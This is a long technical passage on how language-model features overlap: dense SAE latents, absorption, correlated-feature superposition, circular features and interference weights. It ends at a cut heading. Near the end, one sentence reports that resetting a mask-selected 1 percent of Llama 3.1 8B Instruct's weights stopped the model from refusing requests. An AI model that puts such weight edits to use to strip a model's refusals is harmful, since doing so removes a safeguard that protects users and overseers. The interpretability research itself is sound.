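In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied what they call dense latents, those that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. Their figures imply that the dictionary for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B has a little over 100 dense latents out of about 16,000. These make up less than 1 percent of the dictionary but account for at least ten active latents on an average token. The last two layers have more dense latents than the middle layers.

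Researchers had suspected that dense latents were an accident of SAE training, and some had added penalties to get rid of them. To test this suspicion, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on the last layer and found the subspace that its dense latents span, which contains every direction that can be made by combining the latents' directions. They then erased that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained.

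The new SAE developed hardly any dense latents, though it should have developed a fresh set if the training method produced them regardless of the data. When Sun and colleagues instead erased the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents, dense ones appeared as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents also leveled off early in training and did not fall with longer training, whereas a temporary flaw would be expected to fade.

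This is good evidence that some directions in the model are in use much of the time, but not that each dense latent matches one feature. Dense latents occur together so often that an SAE could learn mixtures of the true directions and reconstruct the activations equally well. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy blends of many sparse features, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

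Some of the dense latents that researchers could explain track position, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. A model needs this information everywhere, for instance to predict when a sentence will end, so there is no reason for a position feature ever to be dormant. In the last layer, others raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

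Many dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The toy networks used opposite pairs to store two unrelated features that rarely occurred together. Sun and colleagues think each pair of dense latents instead describes a single line in the model's activation space. An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. When one of the two is inactive, the model may still be using the line they share.

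The line can carry information even when both latents are inactive. To identify position latents, Sun and colleagues measured how far each activation vector extended along a latent's direction. They ignored the threshold below which the latent counts as inactive, because they thought the direction might encode position whether or not the latent fired.

Some pairs in the middle layers appear to change their meaning from one text to the next. The two latents of one pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a second language model judge which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs on which steering worked best, the second model rated 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53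 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers, temporary storage for whatever the text is currently about. If so, no fixed concept lies dormant along such a direction between texts. But they could not rule out that each direction has one constant meaning too abstract for people to recognize.

Another group of dense latents affects the other features without overlapping them much. These latents lie mostly along directions that have little direct influence on any token's score. But before the model computes its scores, a normalization step divides the whole activation vector by a measure of its size, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks everything else in the vector and makes the model's predictions less confident. Removing one pair of these latents made the predictions more confident, and the effect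 was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the normalization factor fixed. This rescaling changes the readouts of active features, but it cannot by itself make an inactive feature look active, because a readout of zero stays zero at any scale.

### When a latent fires weakly

A latent can also fire when its concept is absent. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents responds to Arabic script, which is easy to check because the script has its own characters. When the latent's activation was above 5, 98 percent of the tokens were in Arabic script. When it was barely active, only 25 percent were. Even a weak activation was informative, since 25 percent is nearly 200 times the share of Arabic script in the data as a whole.

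In a larger sample of latents, strong activations also fit a latent's apparent meaning better than weak ones did, according to human ratings. Similarly, Beckmann and Queloz mention that Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge may fire weakly for other bridges.

A latent may activate weakly for several reasons. The model's own feature may respond weakly to related things. Bricken and colleagues raise the possibility that the latent's direction differs slightly from the feature's, in which case it would pick up other features too. Or the weak activation may be interference in the SAE itself, since overlapping features can push a latent's readout over its cutoff.

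L0 counts weakly and strongly active latents equally. It therefore includes some latents whose concepts are absent, which inflates the estimated number of active features.

The cutoff also causes the opposite error. A latent's readout could fall below the cutoff even when its feature is present at low strength, so an inactive latent does not prove that the feature's strength is zero.

### When a latent is inactive but its concept is present

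Sometimes a latent fails to fire even though the model is plainly using its concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such failures when a model had to give the first letter of a word. They used this task because the correct answer is known for every token.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the S. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction overlaps the probe's direction by only 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's overlap. But it fires about five times as strongly, so when each latent fires, it contributes roughly the same amount along the "starts with S" direction.

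Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this contribution. Removing the "short" latent's contribution from the activations sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. But when they first subtracted the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, removing what remained had no significant effect. The activations therefore contained the information that "short" starts with S, and the model used it, even though the latent that seemed to represent it was inactive. They call this absorption because the more specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

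This happens because SAEs are trained to use few latents. The word "short" starts with S, so an accurate description needs two active latents. An SAE can use just one if the direction of the "short" latent includes both features and the S latent stays off whenever "short" appears. The reconstruction is just as good, and the sparsity penalty is lower.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared if one feature occurred only when another did. Absorption can therefore happen without superposition.

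Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and lower L0. So in the SAEs that make a model look sparsest, an inactive latent is the least reliable sign that a concept is absent. The researchers think their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases in which a single other latent takes over completely. It is less clear how often absorption affects concepts other than first letters, but many concepts form the kind of hierarchy that causes it, such as algebra within mathematics.

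Bricken and colleagues found a milder version of this. Their main latent for Arabic script did not fire on a common prefix meaning "the", but another Arabic latent did. Someone who monitored only the main latent would have wrongly concluded that the Arabic feature was dormant on those tokens.

Absorption makes L0 undercount active features, while weak false activations make it overcount them. Nobody has measured the two errors on a common scale, so they may not cancel out.

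### What the dictionary leaves out

Some of what a model represents may have no latent. To estimate how much their dictionary missed, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations of the layer they studied with the SAE's reconstruction, which preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to predicting text. A much larger dictionary, with 131,072 latents, preserved 94.5 percent.

The 79 percent figure doesn't measure the share of features found. A few common features may account for most of a layer's contribution, and many rare ones for the rest. Bricken and colleagues expected many rare features, and they kept finding rarer latents as they enlarged the dictionary. A dictionary is therefore most likely to miss the features that are active least often, which are the ones that the idea of dormant concepts is about.

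If a feature has no latent, its contribution to an activation vector goes into the reconstruction error or spreads over latents for other things. Finding no active latent for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is inactive. Adding more latents may not fix this, since Chanin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that part of the error does not break down into a sum of directions.

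### How much the directions overlap

Overlap is easier to measure at a model's output because this doesn't require an autoencoder. Each token in the vocabulary has a direction there, given by a row of the model's last matrix, called the output head. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated each token as a feature and measured the overlap between every pair of rows. They tested four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

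The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width. The data were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a curve to them.

Random directions would also give 1/m, so the measurement shows that the rows are not badly crowded on average, but not that training arranged them carefully.

An average over billions of pairs can also hide a few large overlaps. Suppose a model with 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 gave each token five neighbors with an overlap of 0.5. That would raise the average squared overlap by only about 4 percent, too little to detect in noisy data. But whenever a token's direction was active at full strength, each of its five neighbors would have a readout of 0.5.

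Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in "strong superposition", meaning that the models represent all the features and let them overlap. In the output head, this results partly from the design, since every token gets a row and there are more tokens than dimensions. Whether the middle layers also represent more concepts than they have dimensions is a separate question.

Their other evidence concerns the prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues and found that under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. The reason is that when one feature is active, the errors in the other readouts grow with the squared overlaps, which themselves shrink as 1/m. They then measured the loss of the four model families on four sets of text and fitted the formula

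L = C/m^α + a constant

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and text. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, implied a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

Causes other than interference could produce this exponent, which describes how loss changes with width. Wider models in these families tend to have more layers, so some of the improvement may come from depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how depth contributes. They also acknowledge that another theory predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, though they think that theory applies mainly when models have more capacity than they need. The fit is consistent with interference limiting language models, but is not strong evidence that it does.

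In the toy networks, frequent features had small, fairly even overlaps, while rare ones overlapped much more, in some networks almost completely. If the same happens in language models, the features that are inactive most of the time also overlap the most. The averages for the output heads can't show whether it does, because they combine common and rare tokens.

The middle layers have no matrix that lists the model's features, so there is no measurement of their overlap comparable to the one for the output head. Overlaps between an SAE's dictionary directions are an unreliable substitute because absorption distorts them. In the artificial example from Chanin and colleagues, the model's features were perpendicular, but the absorbing latent's direction was the sum of two of them, so it overlapped the more general latent by about 0.71. Opposite pairs of dense latents are also misleading, since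 their overlap is close to −1 even though both may describe the same quantity.

### Evidence from single neurons

Some earlier research started from properties that people can label instead of using dictionaries. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested more than 100 properties, including a text's language, parts of speech and facts about people, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each property, the researchers trained linear probes that could use only a limited number of neurons. If a probe works well with one neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the property. If it works much better with several, those neurons may together represent many properties.

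In the early layers, the researchers probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", and found the shared neurons described earlier. Compound words suit superposition well because only one can end at a given token, so the network only has to prevent the active one from triggering the others.

The Pythia models' weights also gave some evidence of more superposition in early layers. In toy networks, superposition is accompanied by a combination of large input weights and negative biases, and this combination was much more pronounced in the first quarter of the Pythia models' layers than in the rest. But this evidence is indirect, and other things could produce the same pattern.

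In the middle layers, some neurons appeared to respond to a single context, such as French text or Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, the same test on one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent.

The researchers stressed how hard it is to prove that a neuron represents only one thing. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, but titles made up less than half of the tokens on which it fired. Most of the rest were in section headings. If a second meaning were rare enough, it would not appear in a random sample of text.

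A probe that needs several neurons is ambiguous too. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for each part of the description. A probe would then need three neurons, even though unrelated features wouldn't share any of them.

Early work with SAEs suggested that few features have their own neuron. Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic latent whose direction had sizable components on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found that only 4 percent of the latents had a direction that one neuron accounted for well. Another 4 percent needed two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92 percent were spread more widely.

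More recent work has moved partly back toward neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* uses "key-value memories" to mean a transformer's own neurons, following an influential interpretation of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". If many extracted features do coincide with neurons, those features have perpendicular directions in the neurons' layer and do not interfere with one another there.

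Features can still overlap in the residual stream. In Bricken and colleagues' transformer, 512 neurons write to a residual stream with only 128 dimensions. Even if each neuron represented only one feature, the directions they write in could not all be perpendicular. By the bound on overlap given earlier, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.08 or more.

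## Is overlap between features always harmful?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that features activate independently. In that case, interference carries no information about the feature being read, and a network can only keep it small or filter it out. But in ordinary text, many features are correlated. A text that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December, so interference from "December" in the readout for "Christmas" is evidence that "Christmas" is present.

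### Two words that often occur together

Suppose a network has one dimension for two words, each of which appears in 5 percent of texts. It can store them as the opposite pair described earlier, but then it misses both words when they appear together, for a squared error of 2.

The network could instead give both words the same direction, with length 0.71. Each word's direction has an inner product of 0.5 with itself and 0.5 with the other's. When both words are present, each readout is correctly 1, with 0.5 from the word's own signal and 0.5 from interference. When only one word is present, both readouts are 0.5, whichever word it is, and the squared error is 0.5.

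The better arrangement depends on how often the words occur together. Let p be the frequency of each word, here 0.05, and let c be the share of texts with one word that also contain the other. The expected error is 2pc for opposite directions and p(1 − c) for a shared direction:

| Texts with one word that also contain the other | Error with opposite directions | Error with a shared direction |
|---|---|---|
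| 5% (independent words) | 0.005 | 0.0475 |
| 33% | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.005 |

Above one third, the shared direction is better than opposite directions. At 60 percent, opposite directions are even worse than storing only one word and always reporting the other as absent, which gives an error of 0.05.

### Compressing the words of Wikipedia

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on real text with a setup they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They divided Wikipedia articles into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained, ignoring word order and repetition. This gave about 1.6 million lists of 10,000 ones and zeros. They then trained the autoencoder from Elhage and colleagues to compress each list into a few hundred to 1,000 numbers and rebuild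 it.

The features here are the words themselves, so nobody has to estimate them. The correlations between features come from real text, unlike in most earlier toy networks.

Interference can help, most clearly in a version of the network without the ReLU. Each readout is again the word's own signal plus interference, but the directions need not have length one, so the signal is ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the direction for word i. The best linear network keeps the m directions along which the word lists vary most. If the lists vary in only m independent ways, the network rebuilds them perfectly, and the interference in each readout equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, leaving aside the constant that the bias handles. The other words' contributions therefore supply exactly the missing part of the signal when the word is present, and cancel when it is absent. In the simplest case, two words always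 occur together and ‖wᵢ‖² = 0.5 for each.

Real word lists vary in more ways than a small layer can capture, so some harmful interference remains. The ReLU and a negative bias can filter out part of it.

### The effect of compression and weight decay

Weight decay, a common training penalty that pulls a network's weights toward zero, favors shared directions because they need smaller weights. To read a word mainly from its own signal, a network needs a direction for that word with a squared length of about 1, so the total squared length grows with the number of words. In the best linear network, the squared lengths add up to only the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the average is 0.02, so adding a typical word to a text would, by itself, raise that word's readout by only 0.02. The rest of the readout would have to come from related words.

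A narrow layer has a similar effect. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 artificial features with correlations like those between calendar months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that matched their correlations. With six to ten, it switched to pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. Six is the fewest dimensions in which 12 features can form such pairs with every pair perpendicular to the others. With 12 dimensions, each feature got its own dimension.

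The networks trained on Wikipedia followed the same pattern. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

The months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. "Christmas" lay near December. A text that mentions all twelve months, such as a table of monthly rainfall, would not falsely activate "Christmas", because the months' contributions to its readout nearly cancel.

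*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains such circles mathematically. It proves that simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear together, must arrange the months in a circle if how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. The predicted shapes closely matched those in large language models. The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including one that places celestial objects on a sphere.

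### Words that need the right context

Constructive interference and filtering can work together on the same word. In an invented example, "Christmas" has a signal of 0.6 from the word itself, an overlap of 0.4 with "December", and a bias of −0.4.

- If only "Christmas" is present, its readout is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- If only "December" is present, the readout for "Christmas" is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.
- If both are present, the readout for "Christmas" is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.6.

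"December" triples the readout when "Christmas" is present, and the bias prevents "December" alone from causing a false activation. Other seasonal words could raise the readout closer to 1, but two such words without "Christmas" would produce a false activation of 0.4.

The trained network behaved much like this. Its readout for "Christmas" was about 0.2 when no other word was present. For both "Christmas" and "Beatles", interference improved the word's readout in 81 percent of the test texts that contained it. The network barely responded to "Beatles" when it was the only word, but in real texts its readouts explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" was present.

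Contrary to the simple picture, a matching input may not be enough to activate the readout for one of these words, because the word also needs the right context. The readout of an absent word also shifts systematically when related words appear, so "non-interfering" is a poor description even when the network is working well. When this interference gets past the filter, it produces a plausible word, whereas interference between unrelated features could produce anything.

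It is unclear how many words benefit from overlap. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words to the required accuracy, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear readout. Prieto and colleagues classify the 522 as "linear superposition", the type that includes constructive interference. But a linear readout also works for a word that has a dimension almost to itself, and the most frequent words are the most likely to get one. The 522 may therefore include many words that gain little from overlap.

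The clusters are also weak evidence that the network has stored each word. Even words whose presence the network recovered poorly lay close to related words. The network represented their general subject but could not reliably distinguish them.

### Why free combinations cost more

In the two-word example, sharing a dimension does little harm if the words almost never or almost always appear together. It does the most harm when they appear together some of the time and neither arrangement suits the data. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by one of the researchers behind the original toy models, describes a more general version of this trade-off.

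Olah distinguishes composition, in which a network represents something by combining features, from superposition. The two compete for the same limited set of activation patterns. If each of m neurons is either on or off, there are 2ᵐ possible patterns. Features that can occur in any combination need a different pattern for every combination, so m neurons can store at most m of them. If only one feature is ever active at a time, each pattern can stand for a different feature. For 20 neurons, the limits are:

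| Features active at once | Most features that 20 neurons can distinguish |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Exactly 2 | 1,448 |
| Exactly 5 | 43 |
| Any number | 20 |

These limits are only counts of patterns, and reading the features back may be difficult. Real neurons also take more than two values, which raises the counts.

Olah's example is a network that represents colored shapes. Four colors and four shapes make 16 possible objects, and four neurons are enough to give each object its own pattern. Suppose a red circle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101. If both appear and the network switches on the neurons for each, the result is 0111, the pattern for a third object. Using one neuron for each color and each shape takes eight neurons, but a later layer can then respond to "red" whatever the shape.

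Many features of text have to combine in this way. A French text can be about cooking, law or football, so a model must be able to represent "this text is French" alongside any of these subjects. Features for two obscure landmarks that never appear in the same text can overlap with much less harm. "December" and "Christmas" do appear together, but each helps predict the other, so they don't combine freely either.

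### Related meanings in real language models

The Wikipedia networks only had to rebuild lists of words, and their training objective rewarded good guesses from context. A language model often has to distinguish closely related things, such as Monday and Tuesday when someone asks about an appointment. Shi and colleagues note that correlated features may support each other or need to be kept apart, depending on the data and the training objective. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a small transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had already appeared, which is nearly the same task as rebuilding a list of words.

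Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied the embedding matrices of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. An embedding matrix gives each token its input vector. The researchers estimated directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, by averaging the differences between the vectors of ten pairs of opposites for each scale. To check the directions, they scored 301 words on each scale and found that the scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7.

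In Gemma 3 12B, many pairs of directions overlapped by less than 0.05, but many others overlapped by 0.1 to 0.3. Random directions in a space with more than 1,000 dimensions would typically overlap by about 0.03 or less. Scales on which people gave similar ratings tended to have similar directions, with a correlation of 0.76. Across the models, three dimensions captured 40 to 55 percent of the variation in the words' scores on all 28 scales, compared with about 11 percent if the scales had been unrelated.

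Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, a transformation that removes correlations across the embedding space. It lowered the agreement with human ratings by about 20 percent, so at least some of the overlap reflects real relationships between meanings. But they did not test whether removing the overlap made the models worse at predicting text.

They then tested how moving a word along one scale affects the others. They moved the word's vector along one direction by 35 percent of its length, restored its original length, and asked the model about the word. For example, moving "winter" toward "beautiful" made the model more likely to choose "kind" over "cruel" when asked which it associated more with winter.

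These side effects were roughly proportional to the overlap between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs, they averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) and were smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. Some effect on the vector is unavoidable. If two directions overlap by 0.3, moving a word's vector by 0.35 along one moves it by about 0.1 along the other. In the experiment, later layers responded to this unintended movement and did not fully correct for it.

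### One feature or several?

Another explanation for this result is that the kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly directions both contain a more general good–bad feature. If each direction had a component of 0.55 along that feature and the remaining parts were perpendicular, the two directions would overlap by 0.55², or about 0.3. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" would then also make it "better", and so "kinder", without any interference between separate features. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because pairs of opposites can differ in more than one respect.

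Researchers can also mistake a single feature that needs more than one dimension for several features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. By grouping similar SAE latents, they found circular features for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

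To see whether models use these circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day.

SAEs tend to divide a circular feature into many latents. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would often have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so an SAE may learn many latents that each cover a short arc. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows this on an artificial circle, where SAEs with up to 24 latents could slightly lower their loss by dividing the circle more finely. With 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbors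 are 15 degrees apart, so their overlap (cosine similarity) is 0.97. A researcher who mistook each latent for a separate feature would report severe interference among 24 features, although the data contain only one two-dimensional feature.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two solutions: a compact group of latents that spans the whole shape and a larger set that tiles it. As a remedy for splitting, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes applying the sparsity penalty to groups of latents, so that using several latents from one group is penalized no more than using one. But grouping doesn't always prevent splitting, and *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that another group-based method sometimes divides one feature between two groups with almost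 perpendicular directions. A small overlap therefore doesn't prove that two extracted directions belong to different features.

A large overlap between two directions does not prove that they represent the same feature. Garg and colleagues show that two features can have almost identical directions and still have accurate separate readouts, if the vectors involved can be long enough. For two directions of length one that are 15 degrees apart, a readout that responds fully to one and ignores the other needs a length of about 3.9. The drawback is that such a long readout would also magnify interference from other features.

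These problems weaken much of the evidence for interference between related features in language models. They don't affect the Wikipedia experiment, in which "December" and "Christmas" are separate features by construction.

The days of the week are harder to classify, and experiments suggest that the circle they form is not a continuous scale. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the vector for a weekday around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. Positions between two days did not encode the time of day either. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.

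Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven distinct states arranged in a circle. But days of the week are naturally discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous concepts such as color.

The model may not use the circle for arithmetic, either. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" with ordinary addition, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the model's internal result for "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". This is compatible with the results from Engels and colleagues if the circle represents the day or month named in the question and other features handle the addition.

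### When zero does not mean absent

A circle or map can also appear without overlap between separate features. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether a property is present (such as whether a text contains the word "December"), from value-coding features, which record a quantity (such as a city's longitude).

To study value-coding, the researchers trained a small network to predict the compass direction between pairs of US cities, such as whether Seattle is northwest of Denver. The network never received the cities' coordinates, and no pair of cities appeared more than once. Even so, a linear readout explained 98 percent of the variance in the coordinates of cities not used to fit it. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22 percent when they removed those directions.

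The cities formed a map because the network needed their coordinates, not because some cities occurred together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a geometric arrangement with how often its features are active together. If the two match, as they do for the months in the Wikipedia networks, superposition of correlated features is a likely explanation of the arrangement.

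"Dormant" makes sense for a presence-coding feature, where a strength of zero means that the property is absent. For a value-coding feature, such as one for longitude, zero can be an ordinary value. A city at zero longitude still has a longitude, and doubling a nonzero longitude gives a different place rather than stronger evidence of the same one. A longitude feature is dormant only when the model isn't representing any place's location, and a readout of zero isn't enough to establish that.

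## Do features that share weights become connected by accident?

So far, interference has meant that the features active on an input shift the readouts of other features. Overlapping directions also create connections between unrelated features in a network's weights, and these connections remain even when none of those features is active.

### How overlap becomes a connection

The toy network from Elhage and colleagues rebuilds its input f as f′ = ReLU(Uf + b), where U = WᵀW. The network multiplies the strength of feature j by Uᵢⱼ and adds the product to the readout of feature i, so Uᵢⱼ acts as a direct connection from feature j to feature i. Researchers call this kind of effective connection a virtual weight because the network stores only W.

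The network's task is to copy each feature to itself. Ideally, U would have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. With three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, it looks like this instead:

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The three ones are the intended connections. The six values of −0.5 are the overlaps between the directions, and they serve no purpose in the copying task. No choice of three directions in a plane would make all the overlaps zero, because at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other.

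Most layers of a language model compute new features instead of copying old ones. Suppose that the first layer's features have directions wⱼ, that the second layer reads its features along directions vᵢ, and that a weight matrix M lies between them. The virtual weight from feature j to feature i is then vᵢᵀMwⱼ. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah considered how a network might fit a large set of ideal connections, Aₖₗ, into the smaller matrix M, and called the result weight superposition. If each ideal connection adds its own term to M, the virtual weights are

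Uᵢⱼ = Σ Aₖₗ (vᵢ · vₖ)(wₗ · wⱼ), with the sum running over every k and l

For directions of length one, the term with k = i and l = j is the intended connection. Every other term is a leak from another connection, scaled by an overlap in the first layer and an overlap in the second.

For example, let both layers arrange three features in a triangle, and let the only intended connection run from feature 1 to a second-layer feature X, with strength 1. The virtual weights are:

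| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To feature X | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To feature Y | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| To feature Z | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One intended connection has produced eight accidental ones. Adding a second intended connection of strength 1, from feature 2 to Y, strengthens the accidental weight from feature 1 to Y to −1, as large in magnitude as the intended connections. The weight from feature 1 to X also rises, to 1.25. Olah noted that weights seem able to interfere constructively, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful. The experiments on Wikipedia have since shown that interference between features can also be helpful.

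### Telling real connections from accidental ones

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied accidental connections, which they call interference weights, in networks whose intended connections they knew. They compare this informal note to preliminary results shared at a lab meeting and ask readers to treat all of its claims with low confidence.

They first trained the standard toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 2 percent of inputs, so inputs had two active features on average. The matrix U has 10,000 entries, of which the 100 on the diagonal are intended. If all directions had length one, the bound on overlap means the other 9,900 would have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

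The researchers then trained a second network that differed only in its random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training data. They plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. This makes sense because both networks need the same connections to do the task, but which feature directions overlap depends on chance.

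Olah and colleagues had stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from a real language model. In a fully trained pair of networks, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed.

Comparing seeds is useful because it doesn't require knowing the intended connections in advance, but it may work less well for correlated features. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in the Wikipedia networks comes from how often the two words appear together, so it would probably recur with a different seed. Finding a connection in both networks would then not prove that it was part of an intended computation.

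### Why dropping small weights fails

In the first toy network, a researcher could find most of the real connections by keeping only the largest weights. Olah and colleagues built a second one in which this doesn't work. Instead of copying its input, the network had to imitate a larger layer with a known set of connections:

y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1)

The network compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions. The matrix A divided the features into 8 blocks and connected about 10 percent of the possible pairs within each block and none between blocks, which left roughly 200 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones. A few of the real connections were strong, but others were close to zero, so their sizes overlapped with those of the interference weights. Any cutoff low enough to keep the weak real connections would also keep many accidental ones.

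This shows that the problem can arise, but not how common it is. Olah and colleagues chose the settings to produce the overlap, which they found difficult, and they could not find a setting in which all the properties they wanted survived full training. Each feature was also active on 30 percent of inputs, so about 38 were active at once in 16 dimensions. The language-model layers discussed earlier appear to be far less crowded.

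### Two definitions and their cost

Olah and colleagues offer two main definitions of an interference weight. The first defines interference as the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, the weight the network would have if it didn't have to squeeze its features into too few dimensions. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if removing it alone raises the network's loss, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

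These definitions can give different results. In the triangle example with two connections, the weight from feature 1 to X is 1.25 and its ideal value is 1. Under the first definition, 1 of the 1.25 is real weight and 0.25 is interference. Under the second, the whole weight is real if removing it raises the loss.

Ideal values are also hard to find in a real model. In principle, researchers could expand the model so that every pair of features has its own independent weight, and continue training until the interference disappears. But the added weights might also let the model learn connections that the original never had, or change what its features represent.

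Both definitions take too much computation to apply to a large model. The first would require training every virtual weight on large amounts of data, and the second would require testing the removal of each one. The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs. Researchers at Anthropic already work with tens of millions of features and worry that they will eventually need billions.

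Olah and colleagues therefore tried four cheaper scores on the toy network:

- the size of the weight
- its average effect on the feature it points to
- a version of the average effect that gives more importance to cases where the target feature is strongly active
- how often the weight has any effect

The researchers counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores that take little compute looked much more promising when the researchers credited each real weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, instead of counting all real weights equally. But they added up the effects of removing each weight on its own, and didn't test removing many weights together.

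Olah and colleagues also suggest training a mask to select which virtual weights to keep. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ranked all the components of language models by training masks on them while varying how many a mask could keep. They also applied the method to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Resetting the 1 percent of weights it selected to their values before fine-tuning stopped the model from refusing requests, while preserving its capabilities.

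### Signs in a one-layer language model

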